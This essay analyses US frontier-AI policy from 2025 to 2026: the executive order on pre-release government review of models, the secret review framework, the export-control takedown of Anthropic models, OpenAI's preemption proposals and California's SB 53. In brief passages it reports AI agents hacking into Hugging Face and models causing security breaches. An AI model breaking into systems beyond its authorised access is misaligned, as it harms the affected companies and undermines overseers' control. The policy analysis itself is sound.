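At the start of his second term in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order, which had imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, according to the law firm Linklaters. By May 2026, his administration was expanding its own testing of AI models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that had put rapid innovation first to beat China.

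The main event in between was Anthropic's announcement in the spring of 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications by itself. The company gave the model to 50 organisations so that they could find and patch flaws in their own software, then planned to add another 70. The White House objected, citing national security and doubting that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government.

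According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director met technology and cybersecurity companies at the end of April, and separately their trade groups, to discuss security concerns about Mythos and other advanced models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans in the same week. Given the timing and subject of these meetings, Mythos is the best explanation for the change of policy.

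Anthropic's announcement therefore influenced the policy's timing by alarming officials. It is harder to argue that the company did this for gain, because the White House first responded by trying to limit who could use the company's new model, and the consequences for Anthropic were worse in June.

The government also wanted early access for a purpose that had little to do with regulation. An official told Politico that one goal was to let intelligence agencies study and exploit new models before Russia and China knew what the models could do, according to a story reposted in Simple News Channel's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026). Those agencies would have wanted an early look at a model like Mythos whatever Anthropic thought about regulation.

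Officials had not decided how strict the framework should be. One plan would have required the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Some officials preferred a system that gave the government first access to new models but no power to block their release. The second idea is much closer to what Trump eventually signed.

### The signing that Trump cancelled

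On 19 May the cyber director's office briefed companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI, on a planned executive order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. Reflection is a start-up that builds open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, so at this stage the White House was briefing a slightly wider group than the three largest developers.

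Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, compared the May draft with the order he signed on 2 June and found two notable differences. The signed order let the government have a model for up to 30 days before other selected organisations received it, down from 90 in the draft. It also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies had to consult.

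Accounts differ on who persuaded President Trump. BGR mentions only David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who reportedly raised concerns. Tech Jack Solutions, a much weaker source, adds Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, citing CBS News and Axios reports that the White House had not confirmed. The accounts are compatible, since all three men could have spoken to Trump.

If Musk and Zuckerberg did lobby the president, their influence probably didn't come from giving the government pre-release access to their companies' models, since rich and famous people can reach a president without doing that. Musk's xAI had signed its testing agreement with CAISI only about two weeks earlier, and Zuckerberg's Meta was not among the five companies that had one.

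Sources disagree more sharply about whether the May draft was mandatory. Tech Jack Solutions describes a mandatory 90-day review. Reuters, writing the day before the planned signing, described a voluntary framework. BGR calls the 90 days a "voluntary preview window" and says the two texts are substantially the same. The draft was most likely voluntary. The earlier Pentagon plan, which would have required testing for models that governments used, may have caused some of the confusion.

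The signed order cut the window from 90 days to 30, which is the clearest case of the text changing towards what industry wanted. BGR reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. Tech Jack Solutions attributes that request to OpenAI and Anthropic, without confirmation from the White House.

But the officials had their own reason to shorten the 90-day period. The order is supposed to get powerful models to hospitals, banks and utilities so that they can repair their software, and a model that spends 90 days with the government may reach them 90 days later. No published memo or email shows which argument led to the cut. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called it only a "minor win for the tech industry", because many other parts of the draft that industry disliked had survived.

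No source links companies to the addition of the commerce secretary. The May draft assigned the work directly to the director of NIST, while the signed order assigns it to the secretary "through" the director. The order uses the same wording for the secretary of war and the NSA, and for the secretary of homeland security and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), so the change may only have been made for consistency. It could also reflect a dispute among officials, since Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House that June over who would review the most powerful models.

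### What Section 3 of the order requires

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to complete two tasks. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers this section the order's most consequential part for AI developers.

The agencies had to develop a classified set of tests of a model's cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director. The wording leaves open whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also decides whether each model meets it. Either way, a developer's model could cross the threshold without the developer being allowed to see where it is, because the agencies share their assessments only "as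 appropriate".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It lets developers ask the government whether a model in development is likely to count as covered. Developers can also give the government a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that receive the model early.

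In the order, the 30 days run up to a model's release to "other trusted partners", though many news stories describe them as running up to its launch. If a company plans to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could receive it on 1 September, 61 days before the public. The order sets no limit on how long trusted partners may have a model before the public does.

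Choosing partners jointly gives officials a say in who a company's first customers are. Early access is valuable because a software company that gets the model a month early can fix flaws in its products before an attacker with the same model finds them. Officials probably wanted this provision more than the companies did, since in the spring Anthropic had picked the organisations that received Mythos and the White House had objected to its list. Cooksey says the provision could worry industry, though a company might also welcome official approval of a choice that could later embarrass it.

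Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, permit or "preclearance" for developing or releasing a model. If BGR's comparison is complete, this clause was already in the May draft, so the last-minute lobbying did not produce it. The clause suits the companies, but it also fits the order's opening passage, in which Trump refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

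The limit covers only what Section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, and it gives companies no right to enforce the order in court.

### Anthropic and OpenAI meet the older powers

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic, an episode that five Democratic senators described in a letter to the administration. The department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline worldwide, according to Gioino (2026) in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White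 House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

The government asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners but did not order it to. After negotiations, OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July. OpenAI could in principle have refused the request, but its managers had just watched a competitor lose two products, so they probably felt more pressure to agree than a request would normally create. Google announced on 21 July that it too had given the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release.

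The restrictions harmed the two companies in different ways. OpenAI's Sam Altman nevertheless told CNBC that his company's experience had been "a very productive process" with things to learn for next time, according to an Axios newsletter. In the same newsletter, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, complained of "far too much confusion" about the vetting. The senators asked what standards and legal authority the restrictions were based on and how a company could appeal. They warned that customers would switch to Chinese models if American ones could be withdrawn at short notice. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that the senators were wrong about the main cause, and that companies choose Chinese models chiefly because they are cheap and easy to adapt.

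The restrictions are strong evidence of government influence over companies. Without a licensing law, officials took two finished models off the market and delayed the full release of a third. The restrictions also changed what the companies wanted from a framework. A voluntary review had seemed like a new burden in May, but by July it seemed like a way to avoid more restrictions like those of 12 June. Noqta's *White House Nears Voluntary AI Release Framework With OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that all three companies were in advanced talks about a standard process to replace the ad hoc restrictions.

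### The edits of July

The cyber director's office sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Smaller developers, outside researchers and the public had no chance to comment. As of 29 July, the open questions still included how the review process would work, how to define a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*).

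Only one of the edits has become public in any detail. Citing Politico, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the companies wanted to keep running A/B tests during development without government interference, and that the White House accepted this. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. AI companies run these tests constantly, so if each version counted as a new release, a company could spend much of the year waiting for reviews.

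This report is the best evidence that companies changed the framework, because it includes both a request and an official decision. But it is a single report from unnamed sources, and it does not give the earlier draft's wording. The companies won a real concession if that draft would have restricted A/B tests, but if it did not mention them, the companies may only have asked officials to write down something that nobody had planned to forbid.

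Companies also learned that they should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, instead of early checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Nolan does not identify who wanted this term. Companies had a reason to want it, because a late handover keeps unfinished research away from officials and leaves little time for a bad result to change the model. Testers also had a reason, since results from an early checkpoint may not apply to the released product. Without a record of who proposed the term, it shouldn't count as evidence of company influence.

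At least one reported term looks like a government demand. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's employees would have limited access to it. Companies use their unreleased models for their own work, so limiting access could be expensive. A company writing the framework for its own convenience would probably have left this term out.

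### What the companies saw, and when

On Monday 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Staff from several companies attended a briefing the next day. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, and Campus Technology also lists Google.

Reports conflict on how much the large companies knew before the briefing. That morning, Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see the framework's details. But Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* and Politico had already reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft before the deadline. Most likely, these three had read a July draft but not the final version, and Meta had probably seen neither.

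It is also unclear what the companies agreed to. Nolan wrote that those at the meeting accepted the arrangement. Campus Technology noted that the White House had not announced an agreement and that no participant had publicly described one. Forlini could not establish whether the text was final. Because the framework is voluntary, a company could have agreed to it in the meeting without deciding whether to submit its next model.

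The White House did not let anyone at the briefing scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so even the companies there have had to rely on memory. This makes it less likely that the companies controlled the text, but they still knew far more about it than outsiders did.

The reported definition of a covered model was loose. The model had to be closed-source, meaning its developer keeps its files private, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the last two terms lacked clear definitions. In September one of Axios's sources summarised the government's position as "you know what I mean". Vague terms give officials discretion and favour companies that can ask the right official what the terms mean.

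The final version also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. That summer, OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed three breaches by its own models. Companies might well prefer not to publicize such incidents. But no one has reported whether the July edits affected incident reporting, and the 2 June order did not call for it.

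### Open-weight models and smaller developers

The framework appears to exclude open-weight models. The order did not exclude them, because it defines covered models only by their cyber capabilities, so the exclusion seems to have been added between June and August.

Nvidia invites the most suspicion. It sells chips to developers of every kind, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a prominent advocate of open models. He met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the week before the briefing, and Nvidia's staff took part in the meetings of 4 August, where open-source models came up, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. This is evidence only that Nvidia had an opportunity to influence the framework, and nobody has reported what Huang asked for.

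The exclusion may also have a practical reason. Many of the open-weight models that worry Washington come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are unlikely to send the NSA an early copy. American officials can download these models like anyone else once they are released. This reasoning applies less well to American open-weight developers, because the government could ask to see their models before release, and nobody can withdraw the models afterward.

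It is unclear whom the exclusion helps. A developer outside the framework avoids a possible month-long wait, which helps a company trying to catch up. But some developers fear that customers will see closed models as government-approved and prefer them. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they didn't know whether they could submit a model.

Smaller companies' wider complaint was that they couldn't read the rules. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source developers from its discussions. Forlini's account, which mentions a "variety of smaller companies", seems to contradict this. Both could be right, because Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. Others may have attended another part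 of the day.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that keeping the framework secret helps the biggest developers. If a large developer and a start-up will both finish a model in December, but the large developer learned in August what officials expect, it can plan for the secure computers, the staff and the extra month. The start-up may not find out until December that it should have done the same. This reasoning is sound, but the advantage remains a prediction, because the scheme is voluntary and no company has publicly blamed it for a lost sale or a delayed product.

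### The argument over secrecy

In a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, 28 organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. They warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models, but accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security. They also pointed out that Congress was writing its own AI rules and could not learn from the framework without seeing it.

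The signatories included the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute, which rarely agree on regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants enforceable federal rules. In an earlier post, it called the framework "the rulebook for ensuring they don't endanger the public" and argued that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot work. In a separate statement, it compared the framework to bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation.

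Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, had the opposite concern. He told Nolan that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach, and called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He and Americans for Responsible Innovation could both be right, because a secret process can be too soft on companies that helped to write its rules and too harsh on a company that falls out of favour. Outsiders cannot tell which is happening.

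The administration has given its reasons for testing models but has said much less about why it is keeping the framework secret. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. When asked about publishing the framework, an official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily share information with everyone just because it was unclassified. The official also said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

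A column in Semafor made a better case for privacy. It argued that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new cyber abilities, which the government would want to keep private anyway. That is a convincing reason to keep the benchmark private, since a published list of hacking tests could help attackers improve their own systems. It is less convincing for the framework, because the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and an attacker would learn little from knowing which office a company should contact or how it can appeal.

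The freedom-of-information lawsuit over the framework also seeks the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). According to the complaint, filed on 1 September, new models were already going through the secret process. If so, the framework was affecting launches while the developers it left out still didn't know its terms.

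### Who had the stronger hand?

Companies and officials influenced each other in different ways. The known changes in the companies' favour, the shorter window and the freedom to run A/B tests, both made the review less burdensome. There is no good evidence that companies chose what the review would test. The focus on cyber capabilities followed from Mythos and suited the agencies in charge. The government also kept control of the benchmark and the threshold, and a say in choosing trusted partners.

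The government's influence was blunter. A directive took two models offline worldwide, a much larger effect than any edit that reporters have traced to a company. Campus Technology lists other sources of pressure, including federal contracts, research funding and classified work. If officials come to expect companies that want those things to participate, leading developers may have little choice. For this reason, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement in October as a "de facto" licensing system, although the order says it does not create one.

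The July consultation offers only rough evidence on whether companies gained influence by giving access. Microsoft and xAI also had testing agreements with CAISI by then, but reports name only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as reviewers of the draft, so an agreement was evidently not enough to secure an invitation. The government had just restricted or previewed launches by those three companies, and officials would have had reason to consult them even if CAISI had never tested a model. Access may have helped by giving the companies regular contact with officials, but this episode doesn't show how much that mattered, because they had also built the models in question.

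### From the autumn to December

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner asked, among other things, whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This was relevant because the White House had asked in September that new models be kept from AISI. Without the text, outsiders could not tell whether that request applied a term of the framework or was another improvised decision.

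The five senators in Gioino's account were in the minority party when they asked for answers, but Democrats then made large gains in the November midterm elections, which WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) called a "blue tidal wave". The law firm expects more congressional oversight in 2027. It advised AI companies to review their past dealings with the government, to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to keep those commitments consistent with what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A private promise to the White House could therefore embarrass a company later, when investigators who can demand documents ask about it.

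Companies have kept making such promises. On 3 December, the chairs of Trump's AI task force and the leaders of AI companies agreed to set deadlines for four main goals of a nonbinding accord with frontier developers, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). One goal is to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, though a company that misses that deadline will not have broken the law.

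## Have companies offered testing in exchange for relief from other laws?

In March 2025 and again that August, OpenAI proposed that developers who work with federal testers should get relief from state AI laws. Nobody accepted the exchange, although California passed a much narrower provision a few weeks after the second proposal. OpenAI's third proposal, in June 2026, would make the testing compulsory but would still end state rules on the same risks.

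### The offer to the White House

OpenAI made its first request on 13 March 2025, in its recommendations for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In a public summary, OpenAI (2025) called for a "voluntary partnership between the federal government and the private sector" and for relief from "overly burdensome state laws", which it thought would help Chinese competitors. In the full submission, OpenAI proposed that companies that worked voluntarily with the federal testing body, then still the US AI Safety Institute, would receive protection from liability and preemption of state rules on frontier model security, meaning that federal law would override those rules.

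Preemption removes rules that a company would have to follow before anything goes wrong, and liability protection limits what victims can recover afterwards. A company with both would have faced few outside checks on the security of its models apart from voluntary federal tests.

OpenAI was also offering access it already gave, since it had signed its testing agreement in August 2024. The offer still had some value to the government, because most developers had no such agreement and a legal reward might have persuaded more of them to sign one. But OpenAI itself would have benefited without providing much new access.

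### The letter to California

Five months later OpenAI took a similar request to California, where legislators were considering SB 53, a bill on frontier models by state senator Scott Wiener. On 11 August Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the request to Governor Gavin Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed a "parallel regulatory framework", such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or entered into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) gave CAISI as an example of such an agency.

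Lawyers call this kind of provision a safe harbour. It treats a company as compliant if the company meets a stated condition, which in Lehane's proposal was signing an agreement with CAISI. A company that signed in January, handed over one model in February and shared nothing for the rest of the year would still have met that condition. Legislators could have added stricter terms, but they would still have been relying on voluntary agreements.

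Most frontier developers would have qualified immediately. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, most of them had already signed the European Code, though Meta had not. The public would also have learned less, because SB 53 was going to make companies publish their safety policies. The Code does not require companies to publish the full text, and the government may keep the results of tests under a CAISI agreement private.

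Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher quoted in Transformer, doubted that OpenAI cared much about harmonising rules, since it had never set out principles for federal regulation. He suspected that it wanted to "make the number of bills go down". OpenAI published a set of principles the following June.

### What federal testers can do that states cannot

Lehane justified the exchange by arguing that CAISI and the European system can carry out reviews that "a state simply cannot do", including tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. He thought a state serious about safety should encourage developers to work with the bodies best able to test their models.

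He was right about the expertise. Suppose a model gives a tester a recipe for a nerve agent. To judge whether the recipe would work, the tester may need to compare it with classified research, which a state employee without security clearance cannot see. Federal agencies also have secure computers and weapons specialists that no state is likely to match. It would be wasteful for each of the 50 states to build its own version of CAISI.

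But SB 53 required companies to publish documents, report accidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. It did not require California to test models. A federal test of a model's knowledge of nerve agents does not replace any of the companies' duties, so the expertise argument supports federal testing but not an exemption from the state's requirements.

Lehane's complaint about duplication is stronger for incident reporting. The RAISE Act, a similar bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025, gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California's SB 53 gave them 15 days in most cases. A company would have had to report the same incident to both states, possibly under different definitions. One federal report could replace both with little loss.

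### What SB 53 lets federal standards replace

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model by the time they release it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

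California lets federal standards replace only the duty to report incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. If a developer tells the office that it intends to follow the designated standard and then does, California treats it as having met the state requirement, even if it reports only to a federal agency. If it falls short of the federal standard, it has broken California law.

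The last step could make a voluntary standard binding. Suppose NIST published guidance that developers should report incidents within ten days, and the office designated it. A developer that opted in and then took 12 days to report an incident could face a California fine, even though no federal law required it to report and California's own deadline is 15 days. Lehane had asked for a voluntary federal agreement that would release companies from binding state duties, which is nearly the reverse.

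A CAISI testing agreement would not qualify under this clause, because it is not a law, regulation or guidance document. The European Code would not qualify either, because it isn't federal. A developer that signs an agreement with CAISI still has to publish its framework and its reports on new models.

Two other provisions of SB 53 affect pre-release access. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can send CAISI an unreleased model without first publishing a report. The law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A contract that forbade a company to publish a test result might therefore override a state duty to publish it. The CAISI memoranda of 2024 probably don't count as contracts, since they were not legally binding, but a future agreement might.

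Companies have so far had to report only a narrow set of incidents. Mission Local reported that, according to Newsom's officials, SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The law counts the theft of a model's files or the loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if someone dies or is hurt, or if the event fits another of the law's categories. A stricter federal standard could cover more incidents, and California would still accept it as a substitute.

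### Did the letter produce the clause?

The timing is consistent with OpenAI having influenced the clause. Lehane wrote to Newsom on 11 August, and legislators amended the bill on 5 September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) attributes the incident-reporting system run by the Office of Emergency Services to the recent amendments. The clause on federal standards gives power to the same office, so legislators probably added it at the same time. OpenAI had also hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic links over the previous year, according to a Politico report that Transformer cited. After the signing, OpenAI praised California for creating a "critical path toward harmonization" with the federal government, Fortune (2025) reported.

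No more direct evidence connects OpenAI to the clause. The committee did not record who asked for it, and OpenAI is on neither its list of supporters nor its list of opponents. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) described the clause as a way to spare businesses "duplicative or conflicting requirements". When he vetoed a previous bill a year earlier, he had cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks, so he did not need to learn about federal testers from Lehane. Industry lobbyists had also complained about a patchwork of state laws.

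Legislative records might answer the question, but they are hard to get. San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the late weakening of the bill's whistleblower protections, reported that a committee disclosed no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing a legal exemption. Wiener could not recall key details of the late changes.

Even if OpenAI did secure the clause, it got much less than it asked for. Lehane had wanted a signature to satisfy all of the state's requirements, but the law accepts a federal substitute for only one duty, and only if the substitute is at least about as strict.

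Other late amendments helped developers more. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, which helped smaller companies but not OpenAI. The committee said legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", which is good evidence that industry pressure weakened it. But nobody has connected those concessions to pre-release testing, and companies could have lobbied for them without giving CAISI any models.

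### The blueprint of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his executive order on AI, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, reproduces the blueprint under OpenAI's title and examines each provision.

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would first build up its staff, funding and secure computers. Congress would then require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test each model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would make that decision, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. The law would also set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer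 could release the model without penalty.

Congress would also preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". States could still regulate subjects such as the protection of young people and AI's environmental effects.

OpenAI asks less of the government and more of companies in the blueprint than it did in its March 2025 proposal. Testing would be mandatory instead of optional, and OpenAI no longer asks for broad protection from liability. It writes that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility", which leaves room for narrower ones. As Khan points out, OpenAI does not say whether following the federal rules would shield a company in court or only count as evidence that it had been careful.

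OpenAI also became much more supportive of state laws. In 2025 it declined to endorse SB 53, but the blueprint praises that law, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as evidence of "a meaningful consensus". OpenAI wants Congress to copy these laws' requirements and add to them. It calls this approach "reverse federalism" because states try out the rules before Congress adopts them.

A company loses little by praising a law that it wants Congress to replace. Still, the blueprint includes duties that SB 53 lacks, including the annual independent audits that California's legislators had dropped. OpenAI would have more duties than California now imposes if Congress passed the whole blueprint, but fewer if Congress passed only the preemption of state laws.

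### When state law ends before federal tests exist

Khan's main warning is that preemption could free companies from state rules before the federal ones work. Congress can end a state law on the day a federal one takes effect, but CAISI would need years to build the tests that OpenAI describes. Those tests are supposed to measure loss of control over a model and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Researchers have no agreed way to measure either.

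The blueprint asks for preemption with a federal framework "in place", but a framework could count as in place once it is enacted, before CAISI has tested anything. If Congress passed the law in January 2027 with immediate preemption, and CAISI ran its first compulsory evaluation in January 2029, then for two years California could not fine a company for failing to publish its safety framework, and no compulsory federal test would have replaced that duty.

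Congress could avoid most of this gap, because the state duties that would disappear are the easiest to copy into federal law. It could adopt California's publication, reporting and whistleblower rules immediately and let each state duty lapse only when the federal version took effect. Only the new tests would have to wait for CAISI to develop them, and no state law would be lost in the meantime. Khan thinks Congress could enact the transparency rules faster than any other part of the blueprint, since companies already write such reports.

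The deadline could also let developers release models before CAISI finishes testing them. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, CAISI can run two evaluations at a time, and each takes 20 days. If five developers submit models on the same day, CAISI finishes two on day 20, two on day 40 and the last on day 60. Three developers could release their models on day 30 with their evaluations unfinished. Khan observes that the rule therefore constrains developers least when the agency is busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. In this example, a 30-day extension would give CAISI just enough time to finish all five evaluations.

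OpenAI also has a reasonable concern. Without a deadline, an underfunded agency could keep a safe model off the market for months, and a hostile one could do so on purpose. In practice, the answer depends on how much money Congress gives CAISI. Khan estimates that a House draft from the same week implies about $100 million a year, and expects the cost of hiring experts to be a bigger constraint than computing power.

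Khan also objects to how CAISI would write its tests. Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop methods for measuring recursive self-improvement with the companies, using measurements they supply. She calls a neutral law built on industry-written benchmarks "in effect, an industry regime". That description would be too strong if CAISI published its methods and had outsiders check them, as she recommends, but the blueprint doesn't require either.

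It is also unclear which state laws federal law would preempt, because neither "severe risk" nor "frontier safety" has a settled legal meaning. If a state punished a developer whose model helped criminals break into bank accounts, the developer could argue that hacking is a frontier risk and that federal law preempts the penalty. The state could reply that it was only protecting consumers. Khan expects years of lawsuits over this boundary unless Congress draws it precisely.

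### What other companies asked for

Anthropic published a federal framework eight days after OpenAI's. According to Khan, it proposes a testing regime modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail.

The difference would matter most after a bad test result. If CAISI found that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, it would recommend stronger safeguards under OpenAI's plan, but the developer could still release the model if it published the finding and its reasons. Under Anthropic's plan, the government could stop the release. Khan says disclosure and later liability are workable for most risks but weak for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo the harm.

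Both companies had let federal officials test their models since 2024, yet they disagreed about how much power the testers should have. They had also differed over SB 53. Anthropic supported the bill without asking for a CAISI agreement to count as compliance. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic said that federal rules would be better in principle but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Anthropic also had a commercial reason to support the bill, because it would make competitors disclose things that Anthropic already disclosed, so they could not save money by dropping their safety programmes.

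Meta had not openly championed the bill, but it called the finished law "a positive step" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). That summer, it had launched a political fund in California that Transformer described as aimed at discouraging AI regulation. Google and Microsoft registered no position on the bill with the committee.

A company that stayed silent on SB 53 may still have opposed it through a trade group. Lima-Strong notes that trade groups whose members include some of the large developers urged Newsom to veto the bill. A company can also welcome a law in public while its trade association fights it. The committee's list is therefore a better guide to which companies supported SB 53 than to which ones opposed it.

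### Preemption in Congress

Congress considered preempting state AI laws without requiring testing in return before it considered combining the two. In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to an unrelated bill, and the Senate removed it by amendment in July, as ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* recounts. The 99-to-1 vote overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Still, the ban's supporters could not hold together a majority for freeing companies from state rules without requiring anything of them in return.

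President Trump then tried to discourage state laws without Congress. In December 2025 he warned states not to regulate AI, but by the following June they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested each federal attempt at preemption since his warning. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November that the group argues neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws. If the group is right, companies that want preemption need an act of Congress.

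The most developed proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026 to gather comments before introducing a bill (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). It would write existing federal AI programmes into law and allow preemption of state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that it would do too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

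The time limit addresses part of Khan's concern. If the federal system failed, states could regulate again after three years, whereas under permanent preemption they would have to wait for Congress to change the law. But if CAISI needed three years to build its tests, the preemption would expire just as the tests became ready.

Like OpenAI's blueprint, the draft pairs a stronger federal system with limits on the states. The blueprint is unlikely to be the reason, since it came out only two days earlier, which is too little time to write 269 pages of legislation. OpenAI's lobbyists could have made the same points to the sponsors in private before the blueprint came out, and Sam Altman was meeting congressional leaders that week, but no published record shows what effect this had on the draft. Both documents also drew on ideas that state legislators had already tested, including incident reporting.

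In July, House members introduced a separate bipartisan bill based on parts of the draft. It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found members more willing to regulate AI but not necessarily ready to act soon. At the end of September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the midterm elections concerned electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

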